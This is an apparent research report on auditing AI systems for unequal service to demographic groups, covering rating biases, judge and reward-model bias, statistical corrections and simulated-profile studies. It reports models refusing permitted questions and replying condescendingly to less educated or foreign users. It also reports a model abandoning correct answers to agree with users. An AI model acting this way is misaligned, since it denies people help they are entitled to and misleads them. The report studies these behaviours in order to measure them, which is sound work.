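*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that scale use varied mostly from person to person and had little to do with demographic traits. This and the previous finding can both be true, because the paper measured whether people treat the steps of a scale as equal in size. A group can space its steps evenly and still give everything a lower number.

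Users' expectations can also distort ratings. If second-language users are used to software that misunderstands them, they may give four stars to an answer that other users would give three. This would hide a service gap, whereas a habit of rating harshly would make one seem to exist.

*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) shows how hard it is to separate harsh raters from badly served users. The study used emotional-support conversations in which help-seekers regularly rated their supporter from one to five stars. It classed help-seekers as minority users if at most 60% of their ratings were four or five stars, and these users accounted for 18.6% of conversations. The group could include harsh raters, people who got poor support, or both.

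Comparisons within each group are more informative. Minority users gave high ratings to 44% of messages that addressed their emotions and 33% of messages that offered questions, information or suggestions. For majority users, the figures were 94% and 91%. Both groups apparently liked emotional support better, by 11 percentage points among minority users and 3 among majority users. But the difference between those gaps is hard to interpret because the majority's ratings had almost no room to rise.

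### Comparing two answers rated by the same person

Suppose three users each rate one answer from an old model and one from a new model out of 10. For all three, the true quality, q, is 4 for the old model's answer and 6 for the new model's. Ana's ratings equal q. Ben always rates one point lower, at q − 1. Chloe avoids low numbers and uses only half of the range, so her ratings are 3 + 0.5q. All three also rate two anchor answers, a weak one with q = 2 and a strong one with q = 8.

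| | Old answer | New answer | Difference | Weak anchor | Strong anchor | Difference as a share of the distance between anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2/6 = 33% |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 2/6 = 33% |
| Chloe | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1/3 = 33% |

Subtracting each person's old rating from the new one removes the effect of Ben's habit, because the same point is missing from both ratings, but it doesn't remove the effect of Chloe's. If everyone in one group rated like Chloe, an auditor would conclude that the group gained half as much from the new model as others did, even though it gained the same amount. Asking only which answer is better avoids this error, since all three people would choose the new one, but it doesn't measure how large the gain is.

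Subtraction also removes anything else constant about a person, including constantly bad service. If Ben rated exactly as Ana does, but both models served him one point worse than they served her, he would still give the two answers 3 and 5. Within-person differences can therefore help estimate the conditional effect, but they cannot measure the service gap. Randomly assigning users to models has a similar benefit and limit. If a whole group rates harshly, that harshness cancels when the auditor compares the two models within the group, but it remains in the gap between groups.

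The anchors also make levels comparable. All three users place the new answer two thirds of the way from the weak anchor to the strong one. Two anchors are needed because there are two habits to estimate. Survey researchers often use anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases that every respondent rates along with their own case. In an audit, a vignette might describe someone who asked for a recipe and got one with an ingredient missing.

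Anchors work only if everyone sees the same quality in them, but a technical answer may be excellent for an expert and useless for a beginner. People must also judge the anchors by the standard they apply to their own conversations. A user who expects little from all software will rate the anchors generously too, so the adjustment will correct for that. It will fail for a user who makes allowances for their limited English when rating their own conversations but not when rating the anchors.

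### Questions that work differently in different groups

When a survey has several questions, an auditor can test each for differential item functioning, which occurs when people in different groups answer a question differently despite being at the same level of whatever the survey measures. Suppose users answer five yes-or-no questions about a conversation, including whether the assistant was polite. Among those who said yes to exactly three of the other four questions, 70% of first-language users and 45% of second-language users say the assistant was polite. The two groups seem equally satisfied otherwise, so the politeness question shows differential item functioning.

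A common test fits this equation to the answers:

log-odds of yes = β₀ + β₁s + β₂G + β₃sG

where s is the user's score on the other questions and G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the group agrees more or less readily at every level of satisfaction. If β₃ differs from zero, the size of the difference depends on the level. The same test applies to a quiz on whether users understood an answer, where an unfamiliar word might make one question harder for second-language readers. The auditor can then drop the question or let its coefficients differ between groups.

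Before dropping the question, the auditor should read some conversations, because the assistant may really have been less polite to second-language users. The test detects a difference but cannot show whether the wording or the service caused it. The test judges each question against the others, so if a group gives lower answers to every question by a similar amount, the test will match its members with less satisfied people in the other group, and no single question will stand out. Detecting that habit requires anchors or an outcome that doesn't rely on opinion.

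### Reward models and judges trained on similar preferences

An auditor who scores a preference-trained model with a reward model may be measuring it against the same target it was trained to meet. In the earlier example of short and long answers, the pooled reward model scored short answers 1.05 higher whoever was asking. The always-short model would therefore score about 0.53 higher than a model that answers short or long at random, for both the majority and the minority, although it suits the minority far less often. A second reward model would be misleading in the same way if its developers pooled similar raters.

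Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured whose opinions seven open reward models favour. The data included PRISM and 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, then converted each score r into a share by dividing e^r by the total for all the answers. Alignment is 1 minus the distance between these shares and a group's answers, scaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

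Alignment with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models, and alignment depended more on the model than on the group. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly. On the opinion surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67 over all groups, 0.91 among income groups and only 0.05 for US citizenship. The models agreed best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Because the models share this pattern, comparing them with each other might not reveal it. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, from models that are now old.

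Part of the shared ordering could be an artefact. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that a prediction spread over many answers tends to match a group whose members disagree with each other, whatever their opinions. They checked their own comparisons with measures that avoid this problem. The 23 open models they tested rated how polite, intimate or offensive a text was, and the ratings came closest to those of White and college-educated people. Models tuned to follow instructions matched White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.047 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also found that models' judgements of what is reasonable most resembled those of older, white, male and more educated respondents. The findings on education are the opposite of Elle's, so an auditor should measure which groups a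 particular judge favours on the task at hand.

Telling the judge whose view to take does not reliably fix the problem. Elle tried three ways of describing a demographic group to the reward models, and most of the models matched the group better without a description. Occhipinti and colleagues found that naming a group moved judges' ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

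Dialect can also make a reward model less accurate. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) translated 1,843 prompts from a standard test set, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into African American English, using rules that speakers had checked. They tested how often 17 reward models scored the better answer higher. Every model did worse on the translated text, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For a prompt about where to have a sick dog put down, one model scored a supportive answer higher in the original and a refusal higher in the translation.

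Even if a reward model's errors are equally likely in both directions, lower accuracy for one group can create a gap in measured win rates. Suppose a new model's answers are truly better 80% of the time in two groups, and a reward model picks the better answer 82% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. The new model's measured win rate will be 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 69% in the first group and 65% in the second.

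All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its translation into African American English. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly from Twitter, 6 models favoured mainstream English, 9 favoured African American English and 2 had no clear preference. Mire and colleagues had to score these texts without a prompt, which is not how reward models are normally used. The drop in accuracy gives an auditor more reason for concern, but it depends on rule-based translations that speakers found only moderately natural, and on the assumption that translation does not change which answer is better.

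Judge models can also weigh qualities differently than users do. In *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents for data science, three recent judge models agreed with people's votes in 66% to 67% of 500 comparisons. The judges gave more weight to statistical justification than people did, and less to visual clarity and presentation. If beginners care more about presentation than experts do, such a judge will be wrong about beginners' preferences more often than about experts'.

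### Judging an answer without the user's circumstances

The same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to cut calories moderately may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

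The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in those fields wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, which depended on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with one of the profiles.

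Answers scored without a user profile averaged about 5, or "safe". When scored with a profile, the same answers averaged between 5 and 6 for users with low vulnerability and about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for those with high vulnerability. This pattern held for all three models and both subjects. Because all users received identical answers, the cue effect was zero, and a test of equal treatment would have found nothing wrong.

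Kempermann and colleagues asked regular users of language models which facts they would disclose, and professionals which facts were most relevant to safety. The two lists largely matched. Adding up to five such facts to the question raised the scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the score the judge gave when it had no user profile.

These scores come from a judge that nobody had compared with human experts. A judge model might mark down any answer whenever the profile describes a vulnerable person. An auditor could check for this by including answers that professionals have written for that person, which a sound judge should score highly.

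### Correcting a judge with a small human-rated sample

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on many conversations with human verdicts on a few. People rate a random sample, and the auditor uses it to estimate the judge's average error:

corrected average = judge's average over all conversations − average of (judge − human) in the sample

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the judge's average in the sample and its average over all conversations estimate the same quantity, so the judge's bias cancels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected average is unbiased at any sample size, although a small sample makes it imprecise.

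Suppose an auditor has 1,000 conversations from group A and 1,000 from group B, and the model met 75% of requests in each. The judge is always right about A, but B's phrasing causes it to fail some good answers, so it passes only 60% of B's conversations. People rate 100 random conversations from each group. For simplicity, suppose these samples match the full sets exactly. People and the judge then each pass 75 conversations in A's sample, while in B's sample people pass 75 and the judge passes 60.

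| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| Judge, uncorrected | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Judge, with one correction for both groups | 82.5% | 67.5% | 15 points |
| Judge, corrected within each group | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

Pooling the two samples gives an average error of −7.5 points. Subtracting it gives the correct average for all users, 75%, but raises both groups' estimates equally, so the false gap between them remains. Removing that gap requires a separate correction within each group.

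The uncorrected gap would also look convincing, because its 95% confidence interval reflects only chance variation in the conversations. With 1,000 conversations per group, that interval runs from about 11 to 19 points. Reporting how often the judge agrees with people would not reveal the error either, since here they agree on 185 of 200 conversations, or 92.5%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found the same kind of error in real data from 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average score from six judge models had what researchers conventionally call substantial agreement with human raters. The judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no clear difference (p = 0.47). A correction based on 30 human ratings per topic gave p =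 0.31. The calculation is the same when the groups are users instead of topics.

How much a judge adds to the human ratings depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and theirs. With n human ratings in a group of N conversations, a refined version of the method, which gives weaker judges less weight, is about as precise as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human ratings alone. For group B, ρ² is 0.5, so the 100 ratings are worth about 182. The interval for the gap between A and B is then about 7 points on either side of zero, compared with 12 points using only the human ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per group, with a minimum of 15, and a ρ² of at least 0.4. The people building the judge must not tune it on these ratings, or the correction will underestimate its errors. Thirty ratings are enough for the method to behave properly, but usually too few to detect a modest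 gap.

When a small group has few ratings, borrowing the correction from a larger group can mislead an auditor whenever the judge's error rates differ between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a correction shared between two models. On biology questions, the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other, and the shared correction led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

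Instead, the auditor can divide the human ratings unequally. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that sampling and correcting each stratum separately can give narrower intervals. In the example, the judge's errors are all in B, so rating 30 conversations from A and 170 from B would shrink the margin from 7 points to less than 6. An auditor would need a pilot study to learn where the errors are.

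Other methods adjust individual verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's stated confidence to match human choices on average within many overlapping groups at once. These groups are based on features of the answers, such as length, but the same mathematics could apply to groups of users. The method can help groups the auditor hasn't listed if the pattern of errors is detectable from the text, but its guarantee is stronger for listed groups.

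All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, an assumption that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) acknowledges may fail where people systematically disagree. If raters from outside B found its phrasing as confusing as the judge did, they too would pass 60 of B's 100 conversations. The estimated error would be zero, and the correction would leave the false gap of 15 points unchanged. Ratings of B's conversations should therefore come from members of B, ideally the users who asked the questions.

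## Auditing with simulated user profiles

An auditor can test how a model responds to a group without recruiting its members. They send the same request several times, change only the details that suggest who is asking, and compare the answers. Economists have long tested employers this way. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which fictitious job applications with white-sounding names, such as Emily, drew 50% more callbacks than applications with distinctly Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha. Chatbots reply quickly and cheaply, so some audits cover millions of answers.

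### Holding the request fixed

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant answers science questions worse when the user seems to have had little schooling. The auditor takes questions with known answers and writes profiles of people with more and with less schooling. Every question then goes to the model with every profile, and also with no profile, each time in a new conversation. Because a model's answers are partly random, the auditor repeats all this a few times and averages the scores. The estimate is

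(1/N) × Σ [Ȳ(q, A) − Ȳ(q, B)]

where N is the number of questions, Ȳ(q, A) is the average score on question q with group A's profiles, and Σ adds up over the questions. A hard question lowers both averages, so its difficulty cancels out.

This estimates the cue effect but doesn't measure how real members of the group fare. People with little schooling may ask different questions, phrase them differently, misread a correct answer or give up after a poor one. They also rarely begin a conversation by describing their education. A model can therefore pass this test and still serve the group badly, or fail it because of a profile no real user would write.

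### Biographies in front of exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They ran the experiment four times on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and marked each response as correct, incorrect or refused.

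One experiment tested combinations of education and English proficiency. The less educated native speaker was Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, and the less educated non-native speaker was Alexei, from a Russian village. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 all scored significantly lower for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, Claude did worse for both Jimmy and Alexei, Llama 3 showed a marginally significant drop for Alexei only, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. The largest drop overall was for Alexei, who was both less educated and a non-native speaker.

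A second experiment compared pairs of biographies that differed in education but had identical hobbies and very similar language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | No biography | US, highly educated | US, less educated | Iran, highly educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
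| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |

Claude's science score fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by at most 4 points for anyone else. GPT-4's scores barely changed when biographies were added. Llama 3 scored much lower on science with any biography, even the highly educated American's, but somewhat higher on misconceptions. Without the no-biography scores in the first column, an auditor would not know that adding any biography changed Llama 3's answers.

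Claude's refusals followed the same pattern as its accuracy. Across all the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% with no biography, 3.77% for highly educated foreign users and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time for every group. The accuracy figures count refusals as incorrect, so refusals explain part of Claude's lower scores. The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. When less educated users were from Iran or Russia, Claude refused some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks.

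### How many profiles stand for a group

These percentages come from thousands of answers but very few biographies. For the experiment on education and English, Poole-Dayan and colleagues print one biography for each of the four combinations and call these a representative selection. The experiment in the table used one biography per column. Another comparison, of Americans, Iranians and Chinese, used one text for each country and education level, with a male and a female name.

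That further comparison used a second set of biographies for some of the same groups, and Llama 3's accuracy gap between education levels reversed. In the table, the model's accuracy on science questions was 7 percentage points lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. With the second set, it was about 14 points higher for the highly educated Americans, even though the model, questions and group labels were the same. The second set isolates the effect of education less well, because the researchers adapted the highly educated biographies from those of real PhD students and had GPT-4 help write the others.

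Claude's result was more consistent. Its science score was lower for less educated Iranians in both sets, by 26 points in the first and 11 to 13 in the second, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size. The details of a biography could still matter. When Claude declined a question about ovulation, it said the subject was unrelated to the fishing, old cars and folk music the user had mentioned. It might have answered if the biography had described an equally uneducated villager who worked as a midwife.

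Running each question four times shows how consistently a model treats Alexei, but not how it would treat other Russians with little schooling. The study's significance tests compare counts of answers, so they don't account for how the results might change with different biographies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to caricature the people they describe, which may have exaggerated the effects.

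The researchers suggest that preference training may be partly to blame, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. The researchers could not check this because they tested only finished models.

All three models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them. Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with profiles of richer and poorer people, but told the models to play those people while solving maths problems. GPT-5 and Gemini got every problem right in every role. This shows how a model performs when it imitates a poor student, but not how it answers one.

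### Changing the name on real requests

Some chatbots store their users' names, whereas few users put a biography before an exam question. Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million first messages from ChatGPT conversations and had OpenAI's models answer such messages as if the users had different names. They used 350 names associated with men or women and with four racial groups in the United States. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on 66 common tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge.

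The judge rated answers from GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's most widely used model at the time, on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference in quality between genders or racial groups.

The study also counted pairs of answers that would reinforce a harmful stereotype. Chance alone produces some of these pairs. Suppose a user asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and the model chooses each meaning half the time regardless of the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the user with a woman's name gets education projects and the user with a man's name gets engineering ones, which looks like stereotyping. In another 25%, the reverse happens. The study therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example.

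For gender, this net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of requests for every model tested. On requests to write a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was above 2%, while the other models' rates stayed below 1% on every task.

Stereotype rates also depended on how ChatGPT received the user's name. Across tasks, they were about twice as high when the name was a stored memory as when it appeared in custom instructions, a short text that users write about themselves. An auditor who tested only custom instructions would have ranked the tasks in much the same order but underestimated the rates for users with stored memories.

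The findings on race are less certain than those on gender. The judge's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.86, where 1 is perfect), but the correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. Names also reached the model in only about 15% of ChatGPT conversations at the time. The study still gives good evidence that GPT-4o mini wrote answers of similar quality for Emily and Lakisha when both sent the same message.

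### Different signs of the same identity

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit's conclusion depends on how it signals identity. They used ten profiles, each defined by an age group, a gender or a race, and conveyed each profile in six ways:

- a name in the system prompt (the instructions that a model receives before the conversation)
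- a name in the user's message
- an explicit statement, such as the user's age, in the system prompt
- an explicit statement in the user's message
- an earlier conversation written by a real person from the group
- an earlier conversation written by a language model imitating such a person

The researchers wrote or chose five versions of each cue for each profile and asked 1,666 questions, including requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Seven models, all versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 or GPT-4o mini, answered each prompt three times. This produced 10,495,800 answers to prompts with a profile and 34,986 to prompts without one.

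For each cue, Weeber and colleagues tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 comparisons, and names in the system prompt in only 1. Conversations with real people, which the researchers considered the most realistic cue, produced them in 9. Another cue reproduced exactly the same differences in only 2 of those 9, and it was a different cue each time. An audit based on explicit statements would therefore have reported many more disparities than one based on real conversations, and often different ones.

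When the models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute or wrote about political issues, earlier conversations often led to lower scores for white users and higher scores for Black users, while explicit statements of race had the opposite effect. Older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age.

Yet answers under different cues were correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Much of this agreement probably comes from differences between the questions. A model will recommend a higher salary for a senior engineer than for a junior clerk whatever the cue, and this difference is far larger than any difference between groups. A gap between groups can therefore reverse while the overall correlation hardly changes.

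Real conversations are more natural than the other cues but are an imperfect standard for judging them, because each group had only five conversations and the researchers did not control their topics. If more of one group's conversations concerned illness, the model might recommend a doctor to that group more often just because of the topic. The significance tests also pooled all the answers. On the personal disputes, each profile and cue had about 52,500 answers, so a difference of less than one percentage point could be significant at the 1% level in a simple test. Such a result is strong evidence of a difference between two sets of five conversations, but much weaker evidence of a difference between two groups of people.

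*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* also compared cues, testing a newer model, GPT-5.2, along with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. It used names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements to signal race or gender in 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, salary or legal advice. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which racial group got the more favourable answers. The same was true for gender. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority is not necessarily right, but disagreement this frequent means that one cue is not enough to establish which group is underserved.

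Refusals can also depend on whether users state their identity or write in a dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused prompts in African American or Singaporean English.

### What a cue carries besides identity

These conflicts arise partly because models often fail to recognise the identity that a cue should convey. In the study with GPT-5.2, each model had to guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from explicit statements, 8.6% to 35.6% from names, depending on the list of names, 9.7% from dialect, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. If names make no difference to a model's answers, the model may be treating two groups alike, or it may not have associated the names with either group.

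A cue can also change the answer without revealing who the user is. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from a prompt in African American English, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other models'. The wording itself seems to have changed the answers. The distinction matters to a developer looking for the cause, but speakers of the dialect get altered answers whether or not the model infers their race.

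Names, biographies and dialects all carry extra information. The name Lakisha may suggest a social class as well as a race, and Alexei's biography includes a village and a love of fishing as well as poor English. The study found that the prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, while the model's guess about the user's race predicted them in seven.

With an open model, researchers can avoid this problem by changing the model's internal representation of the user instead of the text. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated* reports an experiment of this kind on Llama 2 13B, an old model. After the model had solved a maths problem correctly, the user insisted on a wrong answer. The model gave in 62% of the time normally, 97% when researchers shifted its representation towards an educated user, and 39% when they shifted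 it towards an uneducated one. In a follow-up where the user was right and the model wrong, it accepted the correction 86% of the time normally, 99.5% with the educated shift and 64% with the uneducated one. The model therefore underserved both groups, by agreeing with more of educated users' mistakes and rejecting more of uneducated users' valid corrections.

Changing the user's writing is more realistic, but it makes it harder to keep the request the same. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They set the level separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models and had a judge model score the answers.

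More fluent requests generally got better answers. Raising one aspect of the English by one level out of four was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of answer quality, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but poorly organized requests tended to get poorly organized answers.

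Content had one of the larger effects, however, and the instructions for its lowest level called for vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas. Some of these translations may have left out what the user wanted, in which case a worse answer would be weak evidence of how the model treats second-language users. People who checked 100 translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so most were close but not identical. In a separate comparison of similar requests, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers. The study therefore gives more reason to worry about unclear requests than about grammatical mistakes, and its results for machine translations from Chinese may not apply to what second-language speakers write themselves.

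### Running a simulated-profile audit

An auditor should start with requests whose right answer does not depend on the trait under study. Such requests can be hard to identify. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but can be symptoms of a heart attack in women. A model that advises more women than men with these symptoms to go to hospital may be giving both groups good advice.

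The audit should then signal each identity in several ways, favouring those that occur in the product. If the assistant stores facts about its users, the auditor should test stored facts in the format that the model receives. Different lists of names hardly count as different cues. In the study with GPT-5.2, three lists with little overlap changed the answers in almost identical ways (a correlation of about 0.99). Names, dialect and earlier conversations had much less similar effects.

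An audit needs many profiles for each group within each kind of cue. Members of the group can write the profiles or at least check them for caricature. Unrelated details, such as hobbies and jobs, should vary within each group and occur equally often across groups, so that the auditor does not mistake a model's reaction to fishing for a reaction to Russian users. Before the main test, the auditor can ask the model to guess each user's traits to check whether it recognises the cue.

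Auditors should also send the model every request with no profile, as in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study. Adding a neutral profile, about as long as the others but with no sign of the group, would help separate the effect of an identity from that of any extra text. If a model's accuracy is 90% with no profile, 75% with a neutral one and 74% with a second-language user's profile, only the one-point difference between the two profiles can reflect the user's language.

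To analyse the scores, the auditor can use a mixed model, a regression that allows for differences between individual profiles and requests:

Y = α + βG + u(profile) + v(request) + e

Y is the score for one answer, and G is 1 for profiles from the group under study and 0 for the comparison group. The coefficient β is the cue effect. u is how far a profile's scores tend to lie above or below its group's average, v is the corresponding quantity for requests, and e is the remaining variation between answers. For yes-or-no outcomes, the auditor can model the log-odds of success instead of Y. If a model reacts to the cue more on some requests than on others, the equation needs another term for that variation.

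A test that leaves out u treats a thousand answers to one profile as if they were given to a thousand different people. Suppose accuracy varies across profiles within a group with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With one profile per group, the standard error of the gap between groups is at least 7 points, however many questions the auditor asks. With 20 profiles per group, the minimum standard error falls to about 1.6 points (the formula for repeated measurements comes later in the report). With only one profile per group, the mixed model also cannot separate a difference between groups from a difference between two profiles.

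The auditor should run this analysis separately for each kind of cue and report every result, because averaging across cues can hide effects in opposite directions. If a gap appears only when users state their age or race, the auditor can check the chat logs to see how many users do that. If a gap appears with dialect, it could affect everyone who writes that way, even if they never mention who they are.

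## Auditing with real users

An auditor can measure the cue effect with simulated profiles but needs real users to measure the service gap. The auditor can pay a panel to try the models, randomly assign a product's users to different models, or analyse the product's usage logs.

### What panels, live trials and logs can show

With a panel, the auditor chooses who takes part and can ask about first language or schooling before anyone uses a model. Everyone gives ratings because the auditor pays them to, and each person can compare several models on the same request, so panels are good at showing which model a group prefers. But panel members often invent a request because the study requires one, and the answer has little effect on them. A panel member may never find out that a model gave the wrong deadline for appealing against a housing decision, which someone making a real appeal would eventually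 discover.

A randomised comparison among live users tests models on the requests people actually make. If a developer gives a random half of its users a new model for a month, the difference in task completion between the two halves estimates τ(x) for each group, and therefore the interaction. The developer should randomise users rather than single conversations, because a bad answer in one conversation can change what someone asks in the next. It should also record users' traits before the trial starts, since people who have had poor service may be less willing to fill in a questionnaire. Outsiders can rarely run such a trial, because only the developer controls which model a user gets.

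Logs record ordinary use and cover far more people than either method. They can show the service gap among a product's current users and the mix of requests behind it, but not what would happen if those users switched models. Developers seldom share them, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories and report their age and gender. The 202,590 donated conversations included uses, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, that OpenAI's categories merge into broader ones. An auditor who relied on those categories could miss a failure that affected only Urdu speakers.

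The median donor had 60 conversations, but the mean was 162 because some people used ChatGPT far more than others. An average over conversations therefore mostly describes heavy users. To describe the typical member of a group, the auditor should average within each person first and then across people.

### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

PRISM is a public panel dataset built to show how feedback depends on who gives it. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. They matched samples of 300 Americans and 300 Britons to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. In late 2023, participants completed a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Of these participants, 1,396 then had a total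 of 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

Participants wrote the opening message of each conversation, rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers asked each person to have two conversations on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. All participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. Newer models have replaced the 21 in the study, so its rankings are of little use today, but its methods and data are still useful.

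In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues tested whether different people start different conversations. They sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and excluded the rest as outliers. They then estimated how each trait changed the chance of raising each topic, holding the other traits and the type of conversation fixed. Of these estimates, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

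Still, when several people sent nearly identical messages, those people were usually at least as varied as a random selection of participants. An auditor can use these shared messages to compare groups on the same request. In 40 cases, two or more people rated the same answer to the same message, and their highest and lowest ratings differed by an average of 35 points out of 100. Eight people rated one reply to "hello" anywhere from 21 to 100. When one person rated identical answers, the ratings differed by only 6 points on average, so careless use of the slider explains little of the disagreement. Different tastes and different rating habits could both explain the rest.

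### Do model rankings really differ by region?

The second case study ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, treating differences of up to five points as ties. The ranking is based on a hypothetical community that has one favourite model and repeatedly compares it with a randomly chosen rival, switching to the rival with a probability equal to the rival's win rate. A model's score is the share of time it spends as the favourite in the long run.

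Model rankings differed by participants' region. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 was 4 places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was 7 places lower among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model was 7 places higher among those from Africa.

But PRISM had only 60 participants born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and small samples can produce large shifts by chance. The paper's appendix shows how unstable the rankings are in random groups of 10 to 500 people. With 50 people, each pair of models was compared only about 7 times, by 6 different raters. Even with 100 people, Kirk and colleagues found considerable noise, and none of the top ten models was clearly ahead. The appendix does not compare the regional shifts with those in random samples of the same size, so the study has not shown that they are larger than chance would produce. Kirk and colleagues also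 highlighted the largest shifts among 21 models in several regions, and the largest of so many shifts would probably look impressive even if region made no difference.

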